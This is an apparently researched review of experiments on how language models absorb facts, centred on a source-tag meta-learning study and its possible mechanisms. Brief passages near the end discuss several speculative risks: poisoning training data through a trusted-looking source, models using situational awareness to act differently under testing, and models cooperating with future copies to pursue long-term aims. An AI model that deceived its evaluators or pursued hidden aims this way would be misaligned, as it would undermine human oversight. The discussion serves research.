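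To check the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 biographies that appeared at very different rates, and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. They expected an exponent of 1.283 and measured 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. They also tested released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training. Larger models were again accurate on less popular facts, and the relation roughly followed the predicted form, though its slope differed between families.

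*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) similarly argues that structured knowledge crowds out random facts, leaving them far less capacity than the parameter count suggests. However, the paper offers this as a theoretical argument for one of its assumptions and does not measure the effect. Gu and colleagues' theory also assumes that training makes the best possible use of a model's capacity, which real training may not do. The threshold that Chang and colleagues attributed to forgetting between exposures could also apply in the same model.

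The percentages themselves don't apply to large models. Wikipedia makes up less than 0.1 per cent of the training text of OLMo 2, but models of that kind still know much of what it contains, because their size lowers the threshold and many of the same facts appear on other sites. Gu and colleagues saw an abrupt change in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but those training runs were short, at 1 or 2 billion tokens, and used no more than 20,000 biographies. They expect real collections to show a more gradual change overall, because an encyclopaedia contains many kinds of knowledge, each with its own threshold.

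If learning depends on how often a fact appears, a developer can help a model learn some facts by repeating each one more often, without increasing the whole data set's share of the training mix. Gu and colleagues tested this by adding compressed versions of real Wikipedia biographies that listed only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these short entries totalled 30 per cent of the length of the original biographies, a 410-million-parameter model learned 20 times as many facts.

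Removing some facts from the training data can also help a model learn more of them overall. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Ye and colleagues in which pruning the training data helped models make better use of limited capacity. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, a 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million invented biographies when their share of the training data was low enough to leave its general abilities intact. Accuracy rose to 37 per cent when they kept a random half of the biographies, but was almost zero when they kept 62.5 per cent, because each person still appeared too rarely.

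## Can a model learn which sources are reliable and absorb more from them?

In Allen-Zhu and Li's junk experiment, the special token marked biographies whose facts kept recurring, but people usually prefer an encyclopaedia to an anonymous forum because its statements are more often right. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can give a language model a similar preference. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) argued in *Out-of-Context Meta-Learning in Large Language Models*, an earlier workshop version of the study, that models may internalise a text more readily if it is, or appears to be, broadly useful.

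Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine a Wikipedia article stating that "bgn" means Charles Darwin and a 4chan post stating that "qwe" means Marie Curie. Suppose Wikipedia's other claims were consistent with the rest of the training text and 4chan's were not. When later asked about these terms, would the model be more likely to treat bgn as Darwin than to treat qwe as Curie? A model already has many associations with both websites, so the experiments use random strings in place of the website names.

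### The two-stage experiment

The experiment uses 4,000 famous people, half men and half women, chosen from a database of 2.23 million by how often people read about them on Wikipedia. Six questions about each person cover gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. Most of the questions replace the person's name with a random alias such as "xyz", so the model has to link xyz to the person before it can use what it has already learned about them.

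The model can learn whom an alias refers to from a definition, a short string made up of a source tag, the alias and a real name. There are two source tags, both random strings that mean nothing to the model at the start. Suppose they are "zup" and "kem". In stage 1, definitions marked "zup" always agree with the answers to the questions, and definitions marked "kem" never do.

| | Definition | Questions and answers in the training text |
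|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, reliable tag | zup xyz Cleopatra | Answers about xyz fit Cleopatra, for instance that xyz was a queen |
| Stage 1, unreliable tag | kem abc Socrates | Answers about abc describe someone else, for instance a person who lived in the UK |
| Stage 2, reliable tag | zup bgn Darwin | None |
| Stage 2, unreliable tag | kem qwe Curie | None |

In stage 1, the model trains on the definitions for 70 per cent of the people and on five of the six questions about each person. The sixth question is kept for testing. Definitions and questions are separate training examples, so the model never sees a definition next to a question it would help answer. For xyz, the definition helps with the sixth question because the model already knows a good deal about Cleopatra. For abc, the definition points to the wrong person. Some aliases have questions but no definition.

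In stage 2, the model trains only on definitions of new aliases, for people who did not appear in stage 1. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then ask the model all six questions about each alias. They mark an answer as correct if it fits the person named in the definition, whichever tag the definition carries. For example, an answer about qwe is correct if it fits Marie Curie. The score therefore measures how far the model has internalised each definition.

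The design meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison of two sources. It assigns people to the tags at random, the definitions have the same form, and the model makes the same number of passes through all of them, 20 in stage 1 and 10 in stage 2. The questions also avoid giving away the answer. If asked when someone announced the iPhone 4s, for example, a model could give the date without knowing that the alias in the question stood for Steve Jobs. Exact birth dates could identify a person as surely as a name, so the answers give only the century for years before 1900 and the decade for most later ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues were not sure that this precaution was necessary.

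### Why this counts as learning how to learn

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and repeated the training with 20 random seeds. After stage 1, the model did better on the held-out questions for aliases with reliable definitions than for those with unreliable ones. This is unsurprising, since only the reliable definitions pointed to the right answers. The model had fitted the training answers about equally well in both groups, so the difference appeared only on new questions.

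In stage 2, the model again did better on aliases whose definitions carried the reliable tag, although nothing in that stage rewarded it for doing so. The stage 2 loss depends only on how well the model predicts the definitions, so a model could lower it by memorising "zup bgn Darwin" as a string of characters, without using the connection to answer a question. The training text contained no questions about bgn or qwe, so the model could not have learned to treat their definitions differently by correcting wrong answers about them. The difference must have come from what the model had learned in stage 1.

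Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, where meta-learning means learning that improves later learning. MAML, which Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017, deliberately searches for parameters from which a model will generalise well after further training, by accounting for how later updates would change the model's performance. In the source-tag experiment, ordinary training led to parameters with a similar property. If stage 2 had included questions like those in stage 1, internalising more from text with the reliable tag would have helped the model answer them.

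A simpler reading is that the model learned to treat "zup" as "is" and "kem" as "is not", and so correctly interpreted the stage 2 statements as saying that bgn is Darwin and qwe is not Curie. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept this as a natural description of the result, but they don't think it explains why the tags should change what the model learns from an update. They also ran a version without stage 1, using the words "is" and "is not" as the two tags. This reproduced only part of the effect, since the model could name the person better after "is" definitions but did no better on questions about attributes such as the person's country.

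Still, the comparison with "is not" shows how unusual the unreliable source is, because every one of its stage 1 definitions is wrong. A real forum or tabloid gets many things right, so a model can't simply reverse its claims.

### Asking for the name

The six questions test a definition indirectly, because the model has to combine it with other knowledge. Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore also asked for the name itself, using four questions that had not appeared in training: what the alias's name is, what the alias means, what it stands for and who it is. On all four, after both stages, the model gave the name from a reliable definition more often than from an unreliable one. The gap on the first of these questions was considerably larger than on the ordinary questions.

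This may be partly because a model can often guess a gender or a region but is very unlikely to guess "Charles Darwin". The attribute questions also depend on the model knowing the right facts about Darwin.

Each unreliable stage 1 alias could refer to either the person named in its definition or the person the training answers actually described. The model never named the latter. It had five facts about abc, all true of one particular person, but did not combine them to identify that person. A gender, a century, a region and an occupation can fit many people, so this failure is less serious than it sounds, but the model still didn't replace the false name with the right one.

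### A source that is usually right

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how dependable the tags were in stage 1. They gave some false definitions the reliable tag and some true definitions the unreliable one. The setting α is the share of definitions with the reliable tag that are true, and they kept it equal to the share of definitions with the unreliable tag that are false:

α = true definitions with the reliable tag / all definitions with the reliable tag

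At α = 1, the tags predict perfectly whether a definition is true, as in the main experiment. At α = 0.5, they give no information about truth, and the model did not distinguish between them. It still internalised definitions more when they agreed with the training answers, so agreement with other training text had an effect even without a useful cue about the source. As α rose, the model distinguished more strongly between the tags.

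At α = 0.95, when asked for a name, the model was more likely to repeat a false definition that had the reliable tag than a true definition that had the unreliable tag. It did so even though it had trained on five answers that contradicted the false definition and five that supported the true one.

If the same thing happens with real sources, a model would be especially likely to retain a good encyclopaedia's occasional errors, while a correct statement on a bad website would have too little effect. A person who knew only the two sources' records might make the same mistake, but the model also had facts about each alias. It had to infer the name from those facts, however, which it did poorly. The tag might have had less influence if other documents had explicitly stated a different name.

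The sweep also makes the experiment more realistic, since a source no longer has to be always right or always wrong. But it still covers only two sources that mirror each other. On the web, a model would have to learn about thousands of sites with different error rates, many of which appear only a few times in its training data.

### The unreliable source and the unknown one

The unreliable tag made the model internalise less from new definitions, but the model still treated some of them as true, even though every definition with that tag in stage 1 had been false. A model's preference for one source is therefore a poor defence against false claims from another, at least if those claims appear several times in training.

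The model was more selective when the definitions were in the prompt. In a separate run, Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition right before the question, in both training and testing. The model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and ignore those with the unreliable one, and it did the same for new aliases. This task is different and easier because the prompt includes the tag and the name, whereas in the main experiment it includes only the alias.

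Stage 2 also included definitions with a third tag that was new to the model. This tag provides a baseline, because comparing only the two familiar tags can't show whether the model internalises more than usual from the reliable source or less than usual from the unreliable one. On the question about the name, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain.

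At least on that test, the model had not learned to internalise more from a source with a perfect record than from one with no record. The gap between the two familiar tags could therefore be mostly a penalty for the unreliable one. But a penalty alone would not explain why the reliable tag scored lower than the new one. Stage 1 may have tied both familiar tags to questions about attributes, since the definitions helped only with those questions. A new tag would have no such tie, so the model might give the name more readily. The study does not test this explanation.

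When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the two stages into a single round of training, the reliable tag outperformed the new one. The difference between the reliable and unreliable tags was about as strong as before, and smaller batches tended to increase it. But joint training makes the result harder to interpret, because the model is still learning from the stage 1 questions while it learns the new definitions. The two-stage version gives clearer evidence of a change in how the model learns, but in that version an unknown source did best on the naming test.

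### Word order and the reversal curse

A definition has three parts, which in the standard order are the tag, alias and name. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried all six possible orders and found that the effect depended heavily on the order.

When the name came before the alias, as in "zup Cleopatra xyz", the model did very badly at naming the person, and the tags made no difference. This is an example of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described, where language models trained on "A is B" often don't learn "B is A". Training on "Cleopatra xyz" teaches the model to predict "xyz" after "Cleopatra". To answer the question, it has to predict "Cleopatra" after "xyz", which training never made more likely. A model may therefore have to learn the two directions separately, even though a person would treat them as one fact.

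The same problem explains why Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model could not name fictional celebrities from their descriptions. A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that it ignored a document, because the document may have stated the fact in the opposite direction from the question.

The position of the tag mattered too. The effect appeared as usual when the order was alias, tag, name. When the tag came after the name instead, the effect disappeared on the naming questions and was weaker on the ordinary ones. A model processes text from left to right, so in this second order it predicts the name before the tag appears. The tag cannot influence that prediction, and any difference between the sources must come from the later step of predicting the tag. The remaining effect on the ordinary questions is therefore surprising, but the statistical evidence for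 it is strong (p = 4.8 × 10⁻⁸).

One order, with the name first, the alias second and the tag last, produced a misleading result. Scores on ordinary questions seemed higher for the reliable tag after stage 2, even though stage 1 had shown no clear difference (p = 0.14). But during stage 2, scores fell for the unreliable tag and for aliases that had no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect a different mechanism in this case. A gap between two tags can open because the model gets worse at answering in general, so the scores themselves matter as much as the difference between them.

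In real documents, a source's name can appear almost anywhere. A developer might put a web address before the text, while an author's name or a copyright notice may come at the end. The word-order results suggest that a label at the start will have more influence, but they come from three-part strings, which are much simpler than articles. An article may also mention its source, or show that source's usual style, many times.

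### Larger models and other data

Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia models of different sizes. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. They also found it in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B.

The trend with size doesn't show that the effect is very strong in current models, which are far larger than the models tested, none of which had more than 7 billion parameters. The experiment relies on facts about famous people that the model has already learned. A model that hasn't learned that Socrates never lived in the UK can't detect that the definition of abc disagrees with the answers. Larger models have learned more such facts, so they get a clearer signal about which tag is reliable. The trend may reflect this knowledge rather than a greater tendency to favour reliable sources.

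A second data set replaced the people with about 6,900 books, films and other creative works. It had four questions about each, such as who published the work or where its story is set. Pythia-2.8B again internalised more from text with the reliable tag, but the gap on ordinary questions looked smaller than for people. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attributed the smaller gap to the questions being harder. Among the GPT-Neo models, only the largest showed the effect on this data.

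The results are less convincing for T5-3B, which has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, although Krasheninnikov and colleagues count it as a successful replication in their main text. In the two-stage version, the stage 1 difference was barely visible for famous people, and neither that difference nor implicit meta-learning seemed to be present for creative works. When the two stages were combined, something like the effect appeared, but accuracy was falling at the time, and the researchers say it isn't clear what was happening. The evidence is much better for models that simply predict the next token, as most current language models do.

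### Starting from random parameters

All of these models had already gone through pretraining, so they might have learned from ordinary text that some sources deserve more weight than others, then applied this to the new tags. To test whether pretraining was necessary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small model from random parameters on a task with no real-world facts. The model used the Pythia-70M architecture and had about 19 million parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings.

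Each alias stood for a number between 0 and 99. A definition might give xyz the value 42, and a question would be whether xyz's number was in a list of eight. Of the 8,000 aliases, 80 per cent appeared in stage 1, with 12 questions each. As before, one tag marked definitions that agreed with the answers and the other marked those that did not, and stage 2 contained only new definitions.

The model again internalised more from text with the reliable tag. The difference was statistically very clear over 50 runs, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as weak. The result shows that a model can develop this preference without earlier exposure to human sources.

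When they gave the model more questions about each alias, the reliable definitions no longer improved its answers in either stage. The model could then answer up to 99 per cent of new questions correctly, presumably because it could work out the number from the lists alone. This suggests that a model will learn to use a source only if the source contains information that the model can't easily learn from the rest of the data. On the web, where other pages repeat most well-known facts, a source's reputation might matter mainly for obscure ones.

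The last version used images and a 28.6-million-parameter convolutional network, a type of model designed for pictures. An alias was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, and its meaning was a grid of nine labels. A definition showed the digits with a pattern of black and white squares along the top, which served as the source tag, and the network had to produce all nine labels. A question highlighted one digit, and the network had to produce only that digit's label. For each alias, training left out questions about one of the nine positions, so the network needed the definition to get all nine labels right.

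The network did much better on new aliases defined with the reliable pattern, as long as there were at least 50 pairs of aliases and meanings, and the difference grew with the number of pairs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this setting somewhat contrived, and it used joint training instead of two separate stages. But the network handles no language, so it can't have learned the effect from sentences about truth, trust or reputation. The cause is more likely to be something general about how neural networks train.

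### From random tags to misinformation

Krasheninnikov and colleagues list three limitations: they have no conclusive explanation of the effect, they don't formally define internalisation, and they studied it only with toy data. They leave it to future work to reproduce the effect with the kind of text that real language models train on. In their summary of the study, they add that it is still unclear how to separate implicit meta-learning from more mundane forms of generalisation.

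The experiment's toy data is very different from web text. Each definition contains one claim and almost nothing else, always in the same form, and the model trains on it ten or twenty times. A web page contains many claims, and a model may see it only once. The model can also easily check a source's record in the experiment, because each stage 1 definition comes with a set of matching questions. It would have to infer a website's record from whatever other pages cover the same facts.

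Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that teaching a model which sources to rely on could help against misinformation. Developers could train the model on a trusted collection marked with a tag, then put the same tag on new documents. The researchers suggest that this might also reduce bias, if someone can produce unbiased text to serve as the reliable source. The experiments give the idea some support, since the tag affected what the model learned from new definitions. But the effect on ordinary questions was small, the unreliable definitions still had an influence, and the reliable tag did worse than an unknown one on the naming test. Removing a false document would be safer than tagging it as unreliable.

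They also warn that a model could absorb more from unreliable sources, because it learns which sources agree with the rest of its training text, and that text may be wrong. If a conspiracy theory is common enough, the sites that repeat it will seem to confirm each other, and a model might internalise more from them. The same could happen with common misunderstandings and prejudices. Someone could also cause this deliberately by publishing many accurate or mutually consistent pages under one name and then adding a false claim. The result at α = 0.95 makes this worry more concrete, because there the model preferred false claims from a mostly accurate source to true claims from a mostly inaccurate one. No one in the study tried such an attack on real training data.

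Krasheninnikov and colleagues' other main concern is what models learn about themselves from training text, which includes descriptions of how developers train language models and how researchers test them. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of such facts about its own circumstances, and some researchers worry that a model could use it to behave differently during a test. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that implicit meta-learning is one plausible way for a model to acquire true beliefs about the world, including beliefs of this kind. They consider this a reason to remove some material from training data, such as details of how developers evaluate and monitor models.

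Other experiments they cite make part of this argument more plausible. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that a model can combine information from two separate fine-tuning documents to answer a question, even if the prompt mentions neither. But that ability does not depend on a preference for reliable sources. A model that gave every document the same weight could still learn how its developers test it if enough documents described the tests. Implicit meta-learning would at most change how quickly or firmly it learned this, and the measured differences give little reason to expect a dramatic change.

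The most speculative inference is Krasheninnikov and colleagues' suggestion that a language model might adopt functional decision theory after training on texts that describe it. This theory of rational choice can recommend cooperating with other agents who reason in the same way. Although language models train only to predict the next token, a model that cooperated with its own future copies might, in theory, pursue a long-term aim by accepting a worse prediction now to make later text easier to predict. The experiments show that a model can use a stored name to answer questions about a person. They do not test whether it can adopt a principle of reasoning and act on it, which would be a much larger step.

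A two-stage run with Pythia-2.8B takes about six hours on one A100, a GPU common in AI research, so the basic experiment takes little compute to repeat. Useful variations would include longer documents, several sources with different error rates, and facts that each appear only once or twice.

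## Why would ordinary training make a model absorb more from useful sources?

In stage 2 of the source-tag experiment, the model fitted both kinds of definition equally well, yet training on "zup bgn Darwin" improved its answers about bgn more than training on "kem qwe Curie" improved its answers about qwe. Krasheninnikov and colleagues discuss three possible reasons. The first is gradient alignment, in which stage 1 changes how much an update on a definition helps with related questions. The second is selective retrieval, in which the model stores both definitions but draws on them differently when it answers. Third, the model may also have learned what the tags mean.

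### How a step on one text changes the answer to another

A training step on a definition moves the parameters by −η g_D, where g_D is the gradient of the loss on the definition and η is the learning rate. Let g_Q be the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias, paired with the answer that fits the definition. If the step is small, the loss on the question changes by roughly the slope in each parameter times the distance that parameter moved, added up over all parameters:

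L_Q(θ − η g_D) ≈ L_Q(θ) − η g_D · g_Q

The dot product g_D · g_Q is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures gradient alignment, which is how closely the two gradients point in the same direction. When the cosine is near 1, a step on the definition helps with the question almost as much as any step of that size can. When it is 0, the step makes no difference to the question, and when it is negative, the step makes the model worse at answering it.

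Suppose, using invented figures, that the gradients for the definition and the question have lengths 2 and 3, the learning rate is 0.01, and the loss on a one-token answer is 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of 5.0 per cent. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.3, one step on the definition lowers the loss on the question by 0.01 × 2 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.018. If the cosine is 0.02, the step lowers it by only 0.0012. Ten steps with the same effect would raise the probability of the answer to 6.0 per cent in the first case and barely change it in the second. In both cases, each step would lower the loss on the definition itself by 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. A model can therefore learn the text of two definitions equally well and still learn much more about one of the people they describe.

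Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these cosines for the stage 2 aliases during stage 1, before the model had trained on any text about them. Definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with their questions than those with the unreliable tag. The dot products showed the same difference.

This is good evidence that stage 1 prepares the model to learn more from one tag. But by the formula above, better alignment is almost the same thing as learning more about bgn from its definition, at least for one small step, so the measurement doesn't explain why stage 1 has this effect.

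### Why small batches might align gradients

One possible cause is the way training algorithms take their steps. Suppose a model trains on one batch with gradient g₁ and then on another with gradient g₂, both measured at the starting point. The first step changes the parameters, so the second gradient is no longer exactly g₂. Averaged over the two possible orders, the result is

θ_new ≈ θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

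Without the last term, this would be a single step on both batches together. The last term moves the parameters towards a region where g₁ and g₂ have a larger dot product, so learning from one batch helps more with the other. This term arises because training takes the steps one after the other, without anyone adding it on purpose.

In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) found this alignment term in MAML, which searches for parameters that suit further training, and in a simpler method, Reptile. Reptile trains on one task for several steps, then moves the starting parameters partway towards the resulting parameters. With two steps per task, the alignment term is four times as strong in MAML as in Reptile, relative to the ordinary gradient. If Reptile takes one step per task, it becomes ordinary training and the term disappears.

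MAML and Reptile are an imperfect comparison for the source-tag experiment because they take consecutive batches from the same task. The source-tag experiment shuffles together definitions and questions about thousands of aliases, so a definition may be many training steps away from its questions.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, worked out the average effect over a whole pass through shuffled data. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method of taking steps on small batches. They showed that, on average, it behaves as if it were following the slope of a modified loss:

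L + (η/4) ‖∇L‖² + [(N − B)/(N − 1)] × (η/4B) × Γ

Here N is the number of training examples, B is the batch size, and Γ is the variance of the gradients, meaning the average squared distance between each example's gradient and the mean gradient. The last term is an implicit penalty on that variance. At a fixed learning rate, increasing the batch size from 32 to 256 cuts the penalty to about an eighth, and the penalty is zero when one batch contains all the data.

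The variance also depends on the squared distances between pairs of gradients, each of which expands to

‖g_i − g_j‖² = ‖g_i‖² + ‖g_j‖² − 2 g_i · g_j

Training can therefore lower the penalty by making gradients shorter or by aligning them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that in stage 1, aligning the reliable definitions with their questions harms the training loss less than aligning the unreliable ones with theirs, because reliable definitions and their questions support the same answers. This difference would then carry over to new definitions through their tags.

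### What happens with larger batches

If the implicit penalty causes the effect, larger batches should weaken it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this with Pythia-2.8B, combining the two stages into one and training until the model stopped improving. The difference between the tags shrank as batches grew, and effectively disappeared at about 16,000 documents per batch, which was nearly the whole data set. Pythia-1B mostly followed the same trend, though the trend may have reversed at the smallest batches, around 32 documents.

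However, larger batches also reduced accuracy on every group of aliases. A model that has learned little about any alias can't show much difference between two sources, so generally poorer learning might explain the result. Krasheninnikov and colleagues accept that they can't firmly attribute the result to the implicit penalty.

The paper's other measurements give the hypothesis mixed support. For the stage 1 aliases, gradients of reliable definitions and their questions were closer by all three measures (cosine, dot product and squared distance). For the new aliases, the squared distance was about the same for both tags or larger for the reliable one, probably because its gradients were longer. Squared distance is the measure most directly related to the penalty. The result for new aliases doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the penalty acts only on data used in training, but the gradients'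 shared direction carries over to new aliases without their low variance.

The formula also describes a simpler algorithm than the one in the experiment. Smith and colleagues assume plain SGD with a small learning rate, and call one of their approximations extreme. Krasheninnikov and colleagues mainly used Adafactor, but used AdamW for the image network. Both algorithms adjust each parameter's step according to the size of its past gradients.

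*On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo, Klusowski and Shigida, 2023) extended this type of analysis to Adam, on which AdamW is based. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026) found that with common settings and large batches, Adam favours regions where the gradient is larger, though noise from small batches can counteract this. Experiments with a small transformer and a 280-million-parameter Llama model supported the predicted dependence on batch size. But the paper treats the terms that depend on changes in gradient variance as neutral or negligible, so its theory gives a reason for batch size to matter under Adam but no clear reason for definitions to become aligned with questions.

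Gradient descent may also favour connections between facts for reasons unrelated to differences between batches. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that it is biased towards solutions in which a certain combined weight matrix has a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). They say this bias explains why models quickly learn to connect facts with their implications, even when the connection is spurious. A similar bias might help a model connect a name in a definition with the attributes in its questions, though their argument isn't about source tags.

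Smith and colleagues' experiments suggest ways to separate the effect of the penalty from the general loss of accuracy. They trained image classifiers with several small steps on each batch before moving to the next, which weakens the penalty without changing the batch size. Test accuracy fell from 93.5 per cent with ordinary SGD to 88.8 per cent with 16 such steps. Adding the penalty explicitly to the loss improved accuracy at a low learning rate. In the source-tag experiment, researchers could add the penalty to full-batch training and compare models that answer stage 1 questions equally well. If the difference between the tags returned only with the penalty, that would be much stronger evidence that the penalty causes it than the existing batch-size results.

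### How much a cosine can tell us

Gradients can align for reasons unrelated to the facts in a text. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) put the questions from five benchmarks into seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of letters, and structured data. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine similarity near 0.4 after correction for noise, while gradients from the same benchmark in two different classes of format had a cosine similarity near zero. This held for models from several families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and from early in pretraining onwards.

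The reliable and unreliable definitions have the same format apart from the tag, so format alone can't explain the difference. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared each definition only with its own questions, because storing the gradients for every pair would have taken too much memory. The gradient for "zup bgn Darwin" may align just as well with the gradients for questions about other people. In that case, the cosine would reflect a general similarity between tagged definitions and questions, not a link between bgn and Darwin. Comparing each definition with a random sample of unrelated questions would show which explanation is right.

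A small cosine between gradients can still matter if it persists over many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) describes a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating another network's auxiliary outputs rather than its digit predictions. The imitating network reached 55 per cent accuracy on average. The cosine between its gradients for imitation and for digit recognition averaged only 0.0075, but it was positive on 78 per cent of steps. This doesn't prove that the alignment caused the learning.

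### Does the model choose which stored definitions to use?

The selective retrieval explanation assumes that a model stores definitions with different tags slightly differently. In stage 1, only retrieving reliable definitions helps the model answer questions, so it learns to draw mostly on those. In stage 2, the model stores new definitions near older ones with the same tag and treats them the same way.

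A model can learn a way of retrieving facts that applies beyond its training examples. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on some subjects taught a model to infer from examples in the prompt which kind of attribute to supply. It could then do this for subjects left out of fine-tuning, using facts it had already stored. So a habit learned on stage 1 aliases could plausibly extend to new ones.

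Krasheninnikov and colleagues used linear probes to look for signs of selective retrieval. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They gave the model questions about stage 1 aliases and trained one probe to predict whether the alias had a definition and another to predict which tag the definition carried. They then tested the probes on aliases the probes had not been trained on, where guessing would be right half the time.

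Both probes failed with the standard order of tag, alias, name, but succeeded with the order alias, tag, name. Implicit meta-learning occurred with both orders, so it doesn't seem to require information about the tag that a linear probe can read at question time.

The reversal curse probably explains the difference. In "xyz zup Cleopatra", the model has to predict the tag after seeing the alias, so training directly links xyz to zup. In "zup xyz Cleopatra", the tag comes first, so the model never has to predict it from the alias. The successful probe may therefore have detected a link that comes from word order and plays no part in answering the question.

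A failed linear probe is only weak evidence that the information is absent. In *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), three transformers solved a task perfectly, but linear probes at 20 chosen positions in one of them could not find the intermediate state the experimenters had defined. The information may have been spread out or stored in a form that a weighted sum cannot capture.

The tag experiment also gives a specific reason for caution, because the probe could not even detect whether an alias had a definition, although reliable definitions had clearly improved the model's answers. One definition shifts the model's answers about xyz towards Cleopatra, and another shifts its answers about a different alias towards Darwin. These changes need not share a direction that a linear probe could use to detect that an alias has a definition.

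Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore consider a refined version of selective retrieval, in which the model retrieves only from where reliable definitions are stored, and retrieves noise if nothing is stored there for the alias. They think this is plausible, but find it odd that the activations would not show that the model had retrieved noise. In a 2024 summary of the study, they call the original version wrong or incomplete.

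The refined version is hard to distinguish from gradient alignment. Suppose the model uses one set of parameters to answer questions, and training on definitions with the reliable tag mostly changes those same parameters. The gradients from those definitions will then align with the gradients from the questions. In that case, retrieval would describe how the model's parameters produce the effect of an update that alignment describes.

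*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) also shows that whether a model can retrieve a fact depends on the format in which it learned it. A 27-billion-parameter model was trained on facts written as plain questions and answers. It then answered 78 per cent of rephrased questions correctly in the same layout, but only 30 per cent in its chat format. With the fact in the prompt, it answered 80 per cent correctly. Source tags might affect access to facts in a similar way, but the experiment did not test them.

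### Traces of when a model learned something

Selective retrieval would be more plausible if models kept some record of where their knowledge came from. *Fresh in memory* provides the best evidence for a related record, of when the model learned something. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of questions and answers about different aliases, one set after another. A linear probe could then distinguish aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, including aliases the probe had not been trained on. Simple differences in the size of the activations or the model's confidence did not fully explain this.

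The trace lasted surprisingly long. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, the probe was still right about 63 per cent of the time. With further fine-tuning, the model itself could identify which of two training stages an alias came from with about 80 per cent accuracy.

But the trace belongs mostly to the subject, not to the individual text. When both stages covered the same aliases with different questions, probes could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training erased this signal. A model trained on two conflicting claims about one person would need this weaker trace of the individual text to tell them apart. *Fresh in memory* also does not show that models use either kind of trace when they answer ordinary questions. Recency can't explain the source-tag result, because definitions with both tags appeared throughout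 training.

Developers can also attach source tags during training, as *DebugLM* (2026) does, so that the model can later report which data set a response came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that even without such training, traces of the data and its order can appear in a model's output, because models repeat memorised phrases in new contexts. None of this shows that a model gives one source more weight than another when it answers.

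### Has the model simply learned what the tags mean?

The most intuitive explanation is that "zup" comes to mean "is" and "kem" comes to mean "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation useful but don't think anyone could have predicted the result from it. Learning a tag's meaning would help a model that has the definition in its prompt, but nothing in stage 2 requires that meaning to affect how training updates the model's parameters.

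The account also fits the details poorly. If "kem" simply meant "is not", training on "kem qwe Curie" should make the model less likely to say that qwe is Curie, but the model still sometimes said so. A vaguer meaning, such as "this is often wrong", would fit better, but it would also fit almost any size of effect.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Gradient alignment has the most direct support, because the difference appears before the model trains on the new definitions. It is much less certain that small-batch training causes this alignment. The refined version of selective retrieval is still possible. The explanation based on the meaning of the tags describes the behaviour but doesn't give a mechanism for it.

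The unknown third tag beat the reliable one on the naming test. If gradient alignment explains this result, definitions with the unknown tag should also align better with the naming questions, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues reported alignment only for the two familiar tags.

An experimenter could separate gradient alignment from selective retrieval by reversing the tags after stage 2. The model would train on new aliases, with "kem" definitions that agree with the answers and "zup" definitions that do not, and would see no further text about bgn or qwe. If the model retrieves stored definitions according to their tags, its answers about qwe should now improve relative to its answers about bgn. If the difference arose when the model trained on the definitions, bgn should keep its advantage. Further training would cause some forgetting, but this should affect both groups. As a control, another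 model could train on the new aliases without the reversal.

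## Do models learn more from formal, well-spelled text?

The source tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were random strings, so a model could learn which tags were reliable only from stage 1. Real documents seldom have such clear labels, but they do differ in style, and pretraining includes many examples of newspaper prose, fiction and badly typed comments. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which facts a model learns from new text. They fine-tuned models on biographies that contradicted each other and were written in different styles.

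### Two versions of the same person

The researchers invented 1,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. To compare two styles, they gave each person two sets of details that disagreed on all five points and wrote up one set in each style. In a newspaper-style biography, for example, Olivia Hamilton is born in Nanjing in 2012, while in a novel-style one she is born in Paris in 1803.

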